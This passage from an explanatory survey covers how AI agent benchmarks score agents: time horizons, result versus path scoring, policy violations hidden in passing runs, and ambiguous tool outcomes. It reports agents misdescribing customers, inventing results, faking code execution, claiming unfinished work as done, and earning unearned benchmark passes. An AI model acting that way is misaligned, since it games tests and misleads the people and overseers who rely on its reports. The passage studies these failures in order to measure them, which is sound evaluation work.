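ARC-AGI-3 hides more from the agent than any of the other benchmarks. Each puzzle game shows a grid of coloured cells and accepts a few simple actions, with no explanation of what the actions do or how to win. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs, compared with people.

In one public game, the player moves a small block through a maze. The player learns by trial that walls stop the block, that a bar on the screen shrinks with each move, and that a particular tile changes the symbol in a corner of the screen. A door elsewhere also has a symbol, and the level ends only when the player reaches the door with a matching one. Most players learn this by arriving with the wrong symbol. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways, so an agent that forgets what the tile does must use more moves to relearn it.

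Scores on this benchmark rose quickly. When ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, launched the games in March 2026, people could solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

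A model completed a benchmark that no model could do eight months earlier. A low score on any other benchmark here could go out of date just as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra's two results differ by 30 points, which is another example of how much the harness can matter on these games.

### METR's time horizon

A score of 74% on website tasks can't be compared directly with 30% on software projects, because the tasks differ in difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, puts tasks of different difficulty on one scale by measuring how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines an agent's *50% time horizon* as how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person about two hours. The agent usually needs much less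 time than that, and the horizon does not measure how long it can work unattended.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates the time each task takes a human. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of very slow attempts. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

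METR then tries the model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a harness that suits it, such as Claude Code or Codex. It runs the agent six times on each of the main tasks, and staff review runs that may have passed by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts success from human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. If *h* is 4 hours and β is 0.7, the curve predicts success on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is therefore about one hour, a quarter of the 50% horizon.

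The curve describes an average over tasks, and success rates on individual tasks follow it less smoothly. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of completing a particular two-hour task may therefore be far from 50%.

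#### The latest values

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes this wide interval to a nearly saturated set of tasks. When an agent succeeds at almost every task, the results provide little information about where it would start to fail.

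In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. But in May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. For later and stronger models, those tasks can show that the horizon is long but not how long. All the SWE-Marathon projects, at 40 hours or more, are beyond the range that METR can measure reliably.

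METR responded in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but were weaker where the work called for judgment. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Even there the models had improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5.

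#### How much weight the number can bear

The shape of the fitted curve is an assumption, and other reasonable shapes give different horizon estimates. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, METR (2026) found that alternative fits cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

The times humans take to complete tasks add more uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating those times as exact. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the growth rate is much more reliable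 than any one model's horizon. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the growth rate too.

Equal growth in time horizon may also not mean equal growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but both are tenfold increases, and a straight line on METR's chart can hide the difference in difficulty.

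The most serious concern is that the horizon may not apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score most of them. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, since an experienced employee would already know the project and work faster. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when scored on the quality of their work as a whole.

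*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks inside those companies. At 80% success, the horizons implied by METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. The longer horizons were extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap this large, and OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original ones. So although a 12-hour horizon is good evidence about well-specified software tasks, it is weak evidence that an agent can take over a day and a half of someone's job.

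### What the benchmarks cover

The time horizon reduces an agent's performance to one number and doesn't show whether a failure came from a wrong action, a lost memory or a missing check. The table shows what each benchmark could reveal about these three causes. It covers only the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, since the airline and retail tasks resemble those in τ-bench.

| Benchmark | What the agent acts on | What is hidden from it | What it must remember | When it learns the outcome | What the verifier reads | What goes unmeasured |
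|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Verified and Pro | A code repository | The grading tests and the human fix | One problem and the files it has read | After the run | Test results on the changed code | Whether programmers could maintain the code |
| Terminal-Bench | A Linux system | The grading tests | One session | After the run | The final state of the system | Risky commands that leave no trace |
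| SWE-Marathon | A large software project | Stricter tests, a reference solution and the time limit | Hours of work, sometimes through a summary | Partly during the run, from visible checks | Test results, speed and, for some tasks, the interface | Upkeep after delivery |
| WebArena | Copies of websites | Pages it has not opened | One task | After the run | A short answer or the state of the site | Whether it kept to an organisation's rules |
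| OSWorld | A desktop computer | Files and settings that are not on screen | One task | After the run | Selected files and settings | Changes elsewhere on the computer |
| τ-bench | Shop or airline records | Other records, and what the customer has not said | One conversation and the company's rules | After the run | The final database and required facts in the replies | Broken rules that leave the database correct |
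| τ²-bench, telecom | A customer's account and, through the customer, a phone | The phone's settings | One conversation and the company's rules | During the run, if the customer tests the phone | The final state of the phone and account | How clearly it guided the customer |
| AppWorld | Simulated apps | App data it has not requested | One task | After the run | The apps' databases, including unwanted changes | Conversation with the user |
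| GAIA | Web pages and files, mostly to read | The answer and where to find it | Facts from several sources | After the run | A short answer | How it found the answer |
| GDPval | Documents, spreadsheets and presentations | An expert's version of the work | One request and its attachments | After the run | The finished files | Questions to the client and later drafts |
| ARC-AGI-3 | An unfamiliar game | The rules and the goal | Rules from earlier levels | During the run, when a level ends | Levels completed and actions used | Dealing with people, and lasting consequences |

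**Action** is well covered. In every row except GAIA's, the verifier checks something the agent changed or made, so an agent can't pass just by claiming success in its final message. Coverage of side effects is less complete. AppWorld and τ-bench compare enough of the final database to detect an unwanted change, while OSWorld's scripts mainly check the items the task concerns.

Every benchmark has some **hidden state**, but in most of them it causes little of the difficulty the refund agent faced. The three coding benchmarks and GDPval mainly hide the grading material. In WebArena, OSWorld, AppWorld and GAIA, the agent can find what it needs by opening the right page, file or record. Only τ-bench, τ²-bench and ARC-AGI-3 hide things that no single lookup would reveal, so the agent has to question a customer or experiment. None of the eleven is built around tool replies that are out of date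 or don't show whether an action worked.

**Memory** gets less attention. Nine of the rows involve a single task or conversation. SWE-Marathon tests memory over hours, and ARC-AGI-3 requires the agent to reuse rules it discovered earlier. No row has the agent stop, return days later and rely on what it recorded, as an airline agent would if a customer called back about a refund. Separate memory benchmarks exist, but most benchmarks people use to compare agents don't test this.

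No verifier in the table measures whether the agent **checked** its own work. Checking can help indirectly, since an agent that runs the visible tests in SWE-Marathon is more likely to find its mistakes. But an agent that checks its answer gets the same score as one that happens to be right without checking. ARC-AGI-3 can penalize checking, because every extra action can lower the score. Yehudai and colleagues call the lack of a standard test for self-reflection, an agent's ability to correct its own work using feedback, "a critical gap".

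**Delay** is the rarest of the five. In eight rows, the result comes after the run, when the agent can no longer act on it. The visible checks in SWE-Marathon and the customer's phone test in τ²-bench return results almost immediately. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to a real delay, because the agent may make the decisive move long before the level ends and then has to work out which move mattered. Gaia2, a successor to GAIA set in a simulated phone, adds noise and time constraints. None of the eleven benchmarks includes a case where the agent acts, moves on to other work, and learns days later that the action failed, such as a refund that the bank rejected.

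## Should an action be scored by its result or by how it was reached?

Most agent benchmarks score the result rather than how the agent reached it, so an agent can break an important rule and still pass. Scoring the route would catch this, but it can also fail an agent for taking a good route the test's designer did not think of.

### Comparing the state before and after

Result scoring takes four steps:

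1. The evaluator resets the environment, so that every run starts from the same records.
2. The agent works on the task until the run ends.
3. A program compares the final state with the required one. τ-bench builds the required state by resetting the data again and carrying out a reference list of correct actions. AppWorld uses assertions that people wrote by hand for each task, according to *ProST* (2025).
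4. The program checks that nothing else changed.

The last step matters because an agent can do what the user wanted and also cause damage elsewhere. In AppWorld's shared-dinner task, for example, the tests could require one new payment request for each friend and no change to any other table. An agent that sent the right requests but also deleted an email would fail.

Such tests can still miss an extra change to a table that the agent had to change anyway. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) repeated a write in otherwise correct AppWorld runs and found that the tests could still pass. It detected the repeats using AppWorld's counters for each table, which go up whenever the agent adds, updates or removes a row.

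*Agent-Diff* (2026) is stricter. It lists every row that differs between the start and end of a run, and scores the task zero if any difference is not on the expected list. *ComplexMCP* (2026) counts unintended changes separately from required ones, so an evaluator can distinguish an agent that did half the work from one that did all of it but damaged something else.

A run can also score zero because it was never graded. τ-bench grades a run only when the conversation formally ends, and one general-purpose harness on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard often stopped without formally ending it. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that only 51% of that harness's airline runs were graded. Grading the rest raised its success rate from 30% to 43% on the tasks that involve the database, which closed a 13-point gap with a harness built for the benchmark.

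### Checking the steps

Path scoring tests the trajectory against a set of rules. At the airline's refund desk, they could take five forms:

- A required step has to appear in the trajectory, such as a check of the customer's identity.
- A forbidden step must not appear, such as a refund on a fare that the policy excludes.
- An order constraint says what has to come first. The customer should confirm the amount before the agent moves any money.
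- A permission limits what the agent may open or use, such as another customer's booking.
- An evidence rule requires each statement to match something the agent has seen or done. "Your refund has been paid" needs a successful refund call behind it.

*MANTRA* (2026), which checks trajectories against procedure manuals, found that weaker models often broke the natural order by calling a tool that changes data before any tool that reads it. Permissions can also depend on time, as in an example from *GroundEval* (2026) that asks whether an employee could have known on 5 March that a client might leave. An agent that answers "yes" because of a report dated 12 March has used information the employee did not yet have.

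Suppose the airline requires its agent to verify a customer's date of birth before opening a booking. A customer asks for a refund of $686. The agent opens the booking, states the amount and the card, gets a "yes" from the customer, issues the refund and reports it. It never asks for the date of birth, but the customer is who they claim to be.

| Type of score | Test | What the evaluator finds | Outcome |
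|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Required change | One refund of $686 to the right card | Pass |
| Result | No other change | All other records as before | Pass |
| Path | Required step: identity check | Missing | Fail |
| Path | Forbidden step: refund on an excluded fare | None | Pass |
| Path | Order: confirmation before refund | Correct order | Pass |
| Path | Permission: open bookings only for verified customers | Opened for an unverified customer | Fail |
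| Path | Evidence: "I have refunded $686" | Matches the tool's reply | Pass |

The run gets full marks for its result. Its path score is three out of five, or zero if one broken rule is enough to fail. The three out of five is somewhat arbitrary, because a single omission broke two rules that another author might have written as one.

If a stranger with the booking number had called instead, the agent would have taken the same steps and revealed the customer's details. The identity check made no difference to this customer's refund, but the airline needs it because the agent can't otherwise tell which callers are genuine.

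### Successes that break the rules

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often τ-bench gives full marks to runs like this, which they call "corrupt successes". Advani points out that no run can be both a corrupt success and a false success, because only a corrupt success passes the benchmark's test.

Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on each retail and airline task. GPT-5 then acted as the judge. It received the company's policy, the correct solution and the full transcript, and had to identify the turn where any violation occurred. A successful run kept its mark only if it passed six checks:

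- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- It described the policy correctly.
- Its claims about its actions matched what it did.
- It reported data from the tools correctly.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

| Model | Domain | Success rate on τ-bench | Success rate with all six checks | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
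| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The checks changed the ranking as well as the scores. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail tasks by the ordinary measure but fell behind it once violations counted.

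The range of 27% to 78% includes more than successes in which the agent skipped a required step. Only the policy check on actions covers skipped steps and forbidden actions, and most of the other checks concern what the agent said. In the airline runs, the published counts imply that about 11% of GPT-5's successes, 15% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's and 28% of Mistral-Large-3's failed the policy check on actions. Some of those violations were improper offers that the agent never carried out.

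What an agent says can do harm even when the database ends up correct. In one run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but passed the case to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The run scored 1 because the task required the database to stay unchanged, and it did. In another run, Kimi-K2-Thinking made the correct change to a booking but told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m.

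Relying on an LLM judge is a weakness, although Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 flagged and confirmed 124. Their review does not show how many violations GPT-5 missed, so the true rates could be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own transcripts, which might have favoured it in the comparison. All three models are now about a year old, so the figures are not estimates for current models.

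### A checklist for research agents

The position paper *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026), from the language-processing conference EACL, argues that benchmarks for critical work should score the process as well as the answer. An agent may reach a correct answer by recalling an outdated fact, reading only a summary or pretending to run code. The answer then gives false confidence, and when the same methods later cause an error, nobody can trace its source.

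Gritta and colleagues propose that whoever writes a task should also write a list of yes-or-no questions about the steps. An LLM judge reads the whole trajectory and answers them. The compliance score is the percentage of "yes" answers, and the task writer can give important steps more weight. The team tried this on 15 questions from GAIA and five new ones, using three OpenAI models.

One new task was to find how many points drivers older than 28 scored in a particular Formula 1 race. GPT-4.1 gave the correct total, 46, and met 11 of the 12 requirements. Its compliance score dropped 16 points to 84 because it added up the drivers' points itself instead of running code. GPT-4.1-mini misidentified the drivers and so got the answer wrong, yet its compliance score was higher, at 97. o3-mini scored 25 for compliance after skipping the race calendar and pretending to run code.

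The o3-mini result supports the argument, since a wrong answer alone would not reveal that the agent had faked a step. But the other two scores show how much scores depend on the weights. The error that ruined the answer lost 3 points, while correct mental arithmetic lost 16. LLM judges were able to apply such a checklist in the study, and the best one agreed with people on more than 95% of questions. However, 20 tasks are too few to show that agents with higher compliance are more reliable in use.

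### What the logs revealed

Evaluators can also read logs without a fixed checklist for each task. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search 1,634 logs from three benchmarks for shortcuts, violations of instructions and technical obstacles.

On CORE-Bench, agents have to reproduce published research by running its code. Some agents guessed plausible results or wrote invented values into the code. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents came across the correct answer online in eight cases, either in the benchmark's own dataset or in a paper. Some agents carried on without using it.

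The search flagged broken instructions in 45% of successful runs on AssistantBench and 28% on CORE-Bench. The AssistantBench rule covered answers that lacked supporting research, and the CORE-Bench rule covered formatting mistakes in the final report, so these are not rates of cheating.

Logs also show differences between failures that get the same score. In τ-bench runs, agents paid with the wrong card, and one charged $2,010 to a customer with a budget of $1,000. Such a run would normally fail the database comparison and score zero, the same as a run in which the agent declined to book. These examples can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen, because they come from a harness that Kapoor and colleagues withdrew because its demonstrations included real test tasks. They discovered the leak by searching the logs, after spending about $1,000 on the runs.

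A score can also be too low. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors or ambiguities in 25 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. When they removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five runs rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of the rise may come from their method, because they looked for errors partly among tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing hard tasks raises the average. But they also checked each task by hand.

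More recent models still pass in ways that a score doesn't show. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which looks for passes that agents did not earn, found violations in 71 of 104 passing runs by GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Pro. The same model had violations in 10 of 78 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and GPT-6 Astra had none in 68, so the violation rate depends heavily on the benchmark and the model.

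### Why many benchmarks ignore the path

An agent can find a booking by its number, the customer's email address or the flight, and it doesn't matter to the airline which one the agent uses. Scoring by result accepts all three methods without anyone having to list them. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated office software, also gives consistency as a reason to score by result, because a database comparison returns the same score every time.

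Scoring against a reference path can penalise an agent for doing better than the task's author expected. This can happen even when only the result is scored, if the required state comes from a single reference path, as it does in τ-bench. Cao and colleagues describe a simulated customer with a family emergency who wanted to cancel a ticket that the airline's policy did not allow her to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused, and also refused to change the flight. It then found her a new flight for $186. She accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never booked the flight and the run scored 1. Booking it would have reduced the score to 0, because the reference database contained no new reservation.

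Path scoring also needs an accurate record and a reliable judge. Liu found that 68% of the leaderboard's 2,334 public airline records included actions by the grader, which had replayed the reference solution into the same log. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the log contained the complete correct sequence. Scoring the path from those logs would have credited the agent with the grader's work. LLM judges also make errors, as Advani's results showed.

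Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark should predict future behaviour, and that a shortcut may stop working when the setting changes. This is their reply to the objection that "a win is a win", so evaluators should not dictate how an agent succeeds. Their argument is a good reason to discount an answer that an agent copied from a leaked dataset, but a weak reason to penalise a legitimate route just because it differs from the benchmark author's.

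### Enforcing only the rules that matter

A compromise is to pass a run if its result is right and it broke no rule that the airline would insist on even if the final records were correct. Such rules would cover identity checks, consent to payments, other customers' privacy and truthful statements, but not the choice of search tool.

When an agent is scored by how it reached a result, the score depends heavily on which rules are checked. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect scores on τ²-bench. Its wider set of runs included 449 cases of an agent writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which breaks the benchmark's instructions but would rarely matter to a customer.

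The table applies the compromise to cases from this section.

| Case | Result only | Every rule enforced | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund, no identity check | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Regular customer described as a Gold member | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Correct race total from mental arithmetic | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Message and tool call sent together | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| New booking that the customer accepted | Fail | Fail, if the reference allows only a refusal | Fail, unless the required state is looser |

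The compromise handles the first four cases sensibly. The last case needs a change to the result test, because requiring an exact match with one reference database rejects a booking the customer wanted. A better test would allow extra changes that the policy permits and the customer has confirmed, but still catch a deleted email.

The constraints also need careful wording. If a customer has already logged in through the airline's app, the agent may not need to ask for a date of birth. A program that checks for a call to one particular identity tool would wrongly fail that run. The rule should require that someone or something has established the customer's identity before the agent opens the booking.

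An evaluator could try to avoid path scoring by adding tasks in which the caller is an impostor and the correct result is no refund. These tasks would also catch an agent that asks for the date of birth and then ignores a wrong answer. But if one task in 100 involved an impostor, an agent that never checked identity would lose only one percentage point, so the evaluator would have to report those tasks separately.

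Some violations leave no trace in the final state, so scoring only that state will miss them however many tasks are tested. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a job offer before the company has approved it. If approval follows, the final records may look the same as in a proper run, and only the order of events shows that the agent risked making an unapproved offer.

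A program can check that order, and often identity and consent too, which leaves fewer questions for an LLM judge. A reader will often still have to decide whether the agent's statements were true. Reporting the result and the violations separately also helps, because the airline could not tell from a combined zero whether a customer is missing a refund or received one without an identity check.

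## What changes when the agent cannot see the whole state?

When an agent cannot see the whole state, the same tool reply can require different actions depending on what the agent can't see. Suppose the airline's agent calls the refund tool and gets back "status unknown". This is an *ambiguous outcome*, meaning that the reply doesn't show whether the action took effect. Calling the tool again would pay the customer twice if the refund went through, but stopping would leave them without their money if it didn't. A useful test therefore has to distinguish agents that check whether the refund went through from agents that guess correctly.

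A reply that reports success can leave out something important. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that assigns a company asset to an employee. The system also changes the asset's priority, but the reply doesn't mention it. A later transfer then looks acceptable to the agent but breaks company policy.

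### Updating a belief

After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the standard POMDP update from the old belief *b* (the agent's probabilities for the possible states) to the new belief *b′* is:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each new state *s′* after the action, before the agent takes the observation into account. Multiplying by P(o | s′, a) then favours states in which that observation was likely. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

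A status query leaves the refund records unchanged, so the sum is just the old belief. Suppose the agent starts at even odds. The query finds an existing refund 90% of the time, because the records it searches are sometimes out of date, and it never lists a refund that doesn't exist. If it finds nothing, then:

P(refund exists | nothing found) = (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.09

The negative reply cuts the probability from 50% to 9%. A second negative reply would cut it to 1% if its errors were independent of the first reply's. But two queries sent a second apart probably search the same outdated records, so the repeat lowers the probability much less.

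Checking the records before repeating an action is less reliable when the records are out of date. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents on simulated services that sometimes carried out a request but lost the confirmation. When agents checked the records before acting again, they duplicated the action in 0.8% of runs if the records were up to date and 13.4% if they lagged.

### When a check is worth its cost

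For illustration, let a duplicate refund cost the airline $200, a missing refund $100 and a query $2. At even odds, the agent's three options have these expected costs:

- **Stopping** is wrong if there is no refund, so it costs 0.5 × $100 = $50.
- **Retrying blindly** is wrong if there is one, so it costs 0.5 × $200 = $100.
- **Querying first** costs $2 plus the cost of any mistake that remains. The agent stops if it finds the refund and retries if it doesn't. It pays twice only when a refund exists and the query misses it, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The total is $2 + 0.05 × $200 = $12.

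Without a query, the best the agent can do is $50. With a free query it would be $10, so the query is worth buying at any price below $40. In general, if *p* is the probability that the refund exists, *M* the cost of a missing refund, *D* the cost of a duplicate and *m* the chance that the query misses an existing refund, then:

value of the query = min[(1 − p)M, pD] − min[(1 − p)M, pmD]

| Probability that the refund exists | Stop | Retry blindly | Query first | Cheapest |
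|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99 | $2 | $2.20 | Retry |
| 50% | $50 | $100 | $12 | Query |
| 95% | $5 | $190 | $7 | Stop |

When the refund is 95% likely to exist, the query is worth nothing, because even after a negative reply the refund would still be 66% likely to exist and the agent would stop anyway. At 1%, a query could prevent a duplicate, but it would save only $1.80 on average and costs $2. An agent that checks everything is therefore wasting some of its effort.

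The calculation assumes that a retry works and that the first refund is not still in progress, because a refund in progress could go through after a query has found none.

### Rules for designing the test

Several rules for test design follow from this formula. One is that the right action must depend on the hidden facts. If a duplicate did no harm, as when a service recognises and ignores repeated requests, *D* would be zero, so retrying would always be right and a query would have no value.

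The agent must also have a way to find out those facts. If the query missed every refund, *m* would be 1 and the value would again be zero. One of Li's simulated services has no way to list past posts. When a request to such a service went wrong after taking effect, leading models asked a human operator in 87% of runs. That was sensible because the operator could see the true records. Without an operator or a working query, an agent could have earned credit only by guessing correctly or honestly reporting its uncertainty.

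Checking must carry a penalty, or an agent can get full marks by checking after every step. *FinalityBench* (2026) tests decisions about payments. A query of the authoritative record takes five units of simulated time, and an ordinary lookup takes one. The query returns "unknown" if the outcome doesn't exist yet. An agent that spends too long checking misses the shipping deadline, and the customer cancels.

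Finally, the test needs *paired worlds*, two versions of a task that look the same until the agent checks but call for different actions. Suppose an agent never checks and retries a refund with probability *r*. It succeeds with probability 1 − *r* if the refund went through and *r* if it didn't. Its average success rate over the two worlds is ½, whatever *r* is. If it has to succeed in both worlds to get credit, its chance of credit is *r*(1 − *r*), which is never more than ¼. An agent that makes a reliable check can succeed every time.

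The pairing fails if anything reveals the hidden world early, such as a request number or a faster reply. Li looked for such leaks in the agents' behaviour. After a timeout, an agent's first action was the same in 87% of pairs of different worlds and in 82% of repeated runs of a single world, so the agents apparently couldn't tell the worlds apart. It also helps to run the fixed habits as baselines, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) does with blind retrying and immediate stopping.

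### AGIBenchmark

In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) applied the paired design to 24 tasks they wrote, each from a different family. The tasks include booking a train, refunding an order, matching invoices and repairing code. The team ran 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in the same harness.

Each model did all 24 tasks once under ordinary conditions and once with a correction partway through. It also did the 12 tasks that require changing the environment twice more with an ambiguous reply, once when the action had taken effect and once when it had not. That makes 72 runs per model and 1,080 in total.

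In one task, a traveller needs a train and a hotel for a conference. She already has a return ticket, but a timetable change has left her only four minutes to change trains, and the travel rules require twelve. The agent has to book the outbound train and the hotel, move the return journey to a suitable train, keep new spending within 290 and send her the itinerary.

In the ambiguous version, the first outbound booking returns "submitted", with a message that the result is not yet confirmed. In one world the ticket exists, and booking again would leave her with two. In the other there is no ticket, so an agent that carries on without checking leaves her with no way to get there. The agent can find out which world it is in by using a tool that lists her bookings. The verifier reads the simulated records directly, which the grader of a live system may not be able to do.

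| Condition, on the same 12 tasks | Runs completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 70 of 180 (39%) |
| Ambiguous reply, action had taken effect | 67 of 180 (37%) |
| Ambiguous reply, action had not taken effect | 14 of 180 (8%) |

Testing only the hidden world in which the action had taken effect would have suggested that ambiguous replies hardly matter. The two strongest models show the same pattern. Gemma 4 31B completed 11 of the 12 tasks in ordinary runs, 10 when the action had taken effect and 2 when it had not. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 model completed 11, 9 and 2, respectively.

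The agents' actions after an ambiguous reply help explain the drop. Such a reply occurred in 310 of the 360 runs designed to produce one. In 63 of these, the agent first made a successful query that covered the affected item, and in 12 it first made a related retry. In the other 235 it did neither, although in some of them it made attempts that the tools rejected. The agent still submitted its work as finished in 214 of the 235.

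Those 235 agents completed 52 of 119 runs when the action had taken effect and none of 116 when it hadn't. The most common mistake was therefore to treat "submitted" as "done". Duplicates were much less common, occurring in at most 17 of the 157 runs in which the action had taken effect and the reply was ambiguous.

An agent can't complete the tasks in the harder world without querying or retrying, so all 14 successes must have come from the 37 runs in which the agent did so. But this doesn't show how much querying or retrying would have helped the other agents, since the ones that did it may have been better at the tasks anyway. Six of the successes came from a single task, planning a weekend trip, and eight of the 12 tasks had none.

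Zhu and colleagues state further limits. They ran each task only once in each condition and hidden world, so they cannot separate the effect of the reply from ordinary variation between runs. The comparison of the two worlds was exploratory, and they classified the agents' next steps only after seeing the scores. The gap between 67 and 14 is too large to dismiss as noise, but the exact rates could change with other tasks. A reference solution also takes only 10 to 18 of the 64 tool calls allowed, which leaves agents many calls for checking, so the benchmark hardly tests whether an agent knows when a check isn't worth making.

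The results also don't cover the strongest current agents. Zhu and colleagues tested compressed models that run on a single computer, and three of the 15 completed no ordinary task. Li tested leading models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in a similar pair of worlds, with an instruction to perform every action exactly once. When an action had gone through but its confirmation was lost, these models repeated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. When the request had never gone through, they completed the task in 99% of runs. Removing the instruction made weaker models repeat actions more often but did not affect the strongest.

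Model strength probably explains much of the difference, but the wording of the reply may matter too. Li's services returned a timeout or an error, which is a more obvious reason to check than "submitted".

### When the agent receives a correction

The correction condition tests whether an agent replaces outdated information. The agent starts with an earlier version of one fact, such as a conference date that is a day too late. When it first uses that information, it receives a notice of what has changed and where to read the current version. The final task is the same as the ordinary one, and an agent that keeps using the old fact fails.

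Across 360 pairs of runs, models failed to repeat 52 of their 129 ordinary successes, while 20 pairs went from failure to success. Those 20 suggest that chance accounts for some of the 52 failures. The three software tasks improved overall, with seven changes to success and one to failure.

In most tasks the notice arrives before the agent has booked or changed anything, so the condition mainly tests whether the agent rereads and recalculates. It provides little evidence of whether the agent can undo a mistake.

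### Answering while several answers are still possible

An agent may also answer when, by its own account, it lacks evidence. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this by having agents list, before each action, the answers they still considered possible.

In one of their tasks, a red cylinder is hidden under one of four cups. The agent lifts cup 1 and finds a green cylinder, then lifts cup 3 and finds nothing. The red cylinder must be under cup 2 or cup 4, and each is equally likely. An immediate answer would be right half the time, but lifting either cup would settle the question in one more step, so here the agent should clearly look again.

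The researchers tested three small open models that read images and text. The tasks included Minesweeper, puzzles that show only part of a picture at a time, and robot errands in a simulated kitchen. They counted the evidence as sufficient when one answer had a probability of at least 95%. In the kitchen, they counted it as sufficient when the agent had met every requirement for evidence.

The untrained models were prompted to wait until the evidence identified the answer. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own list still held several possible answers, they answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

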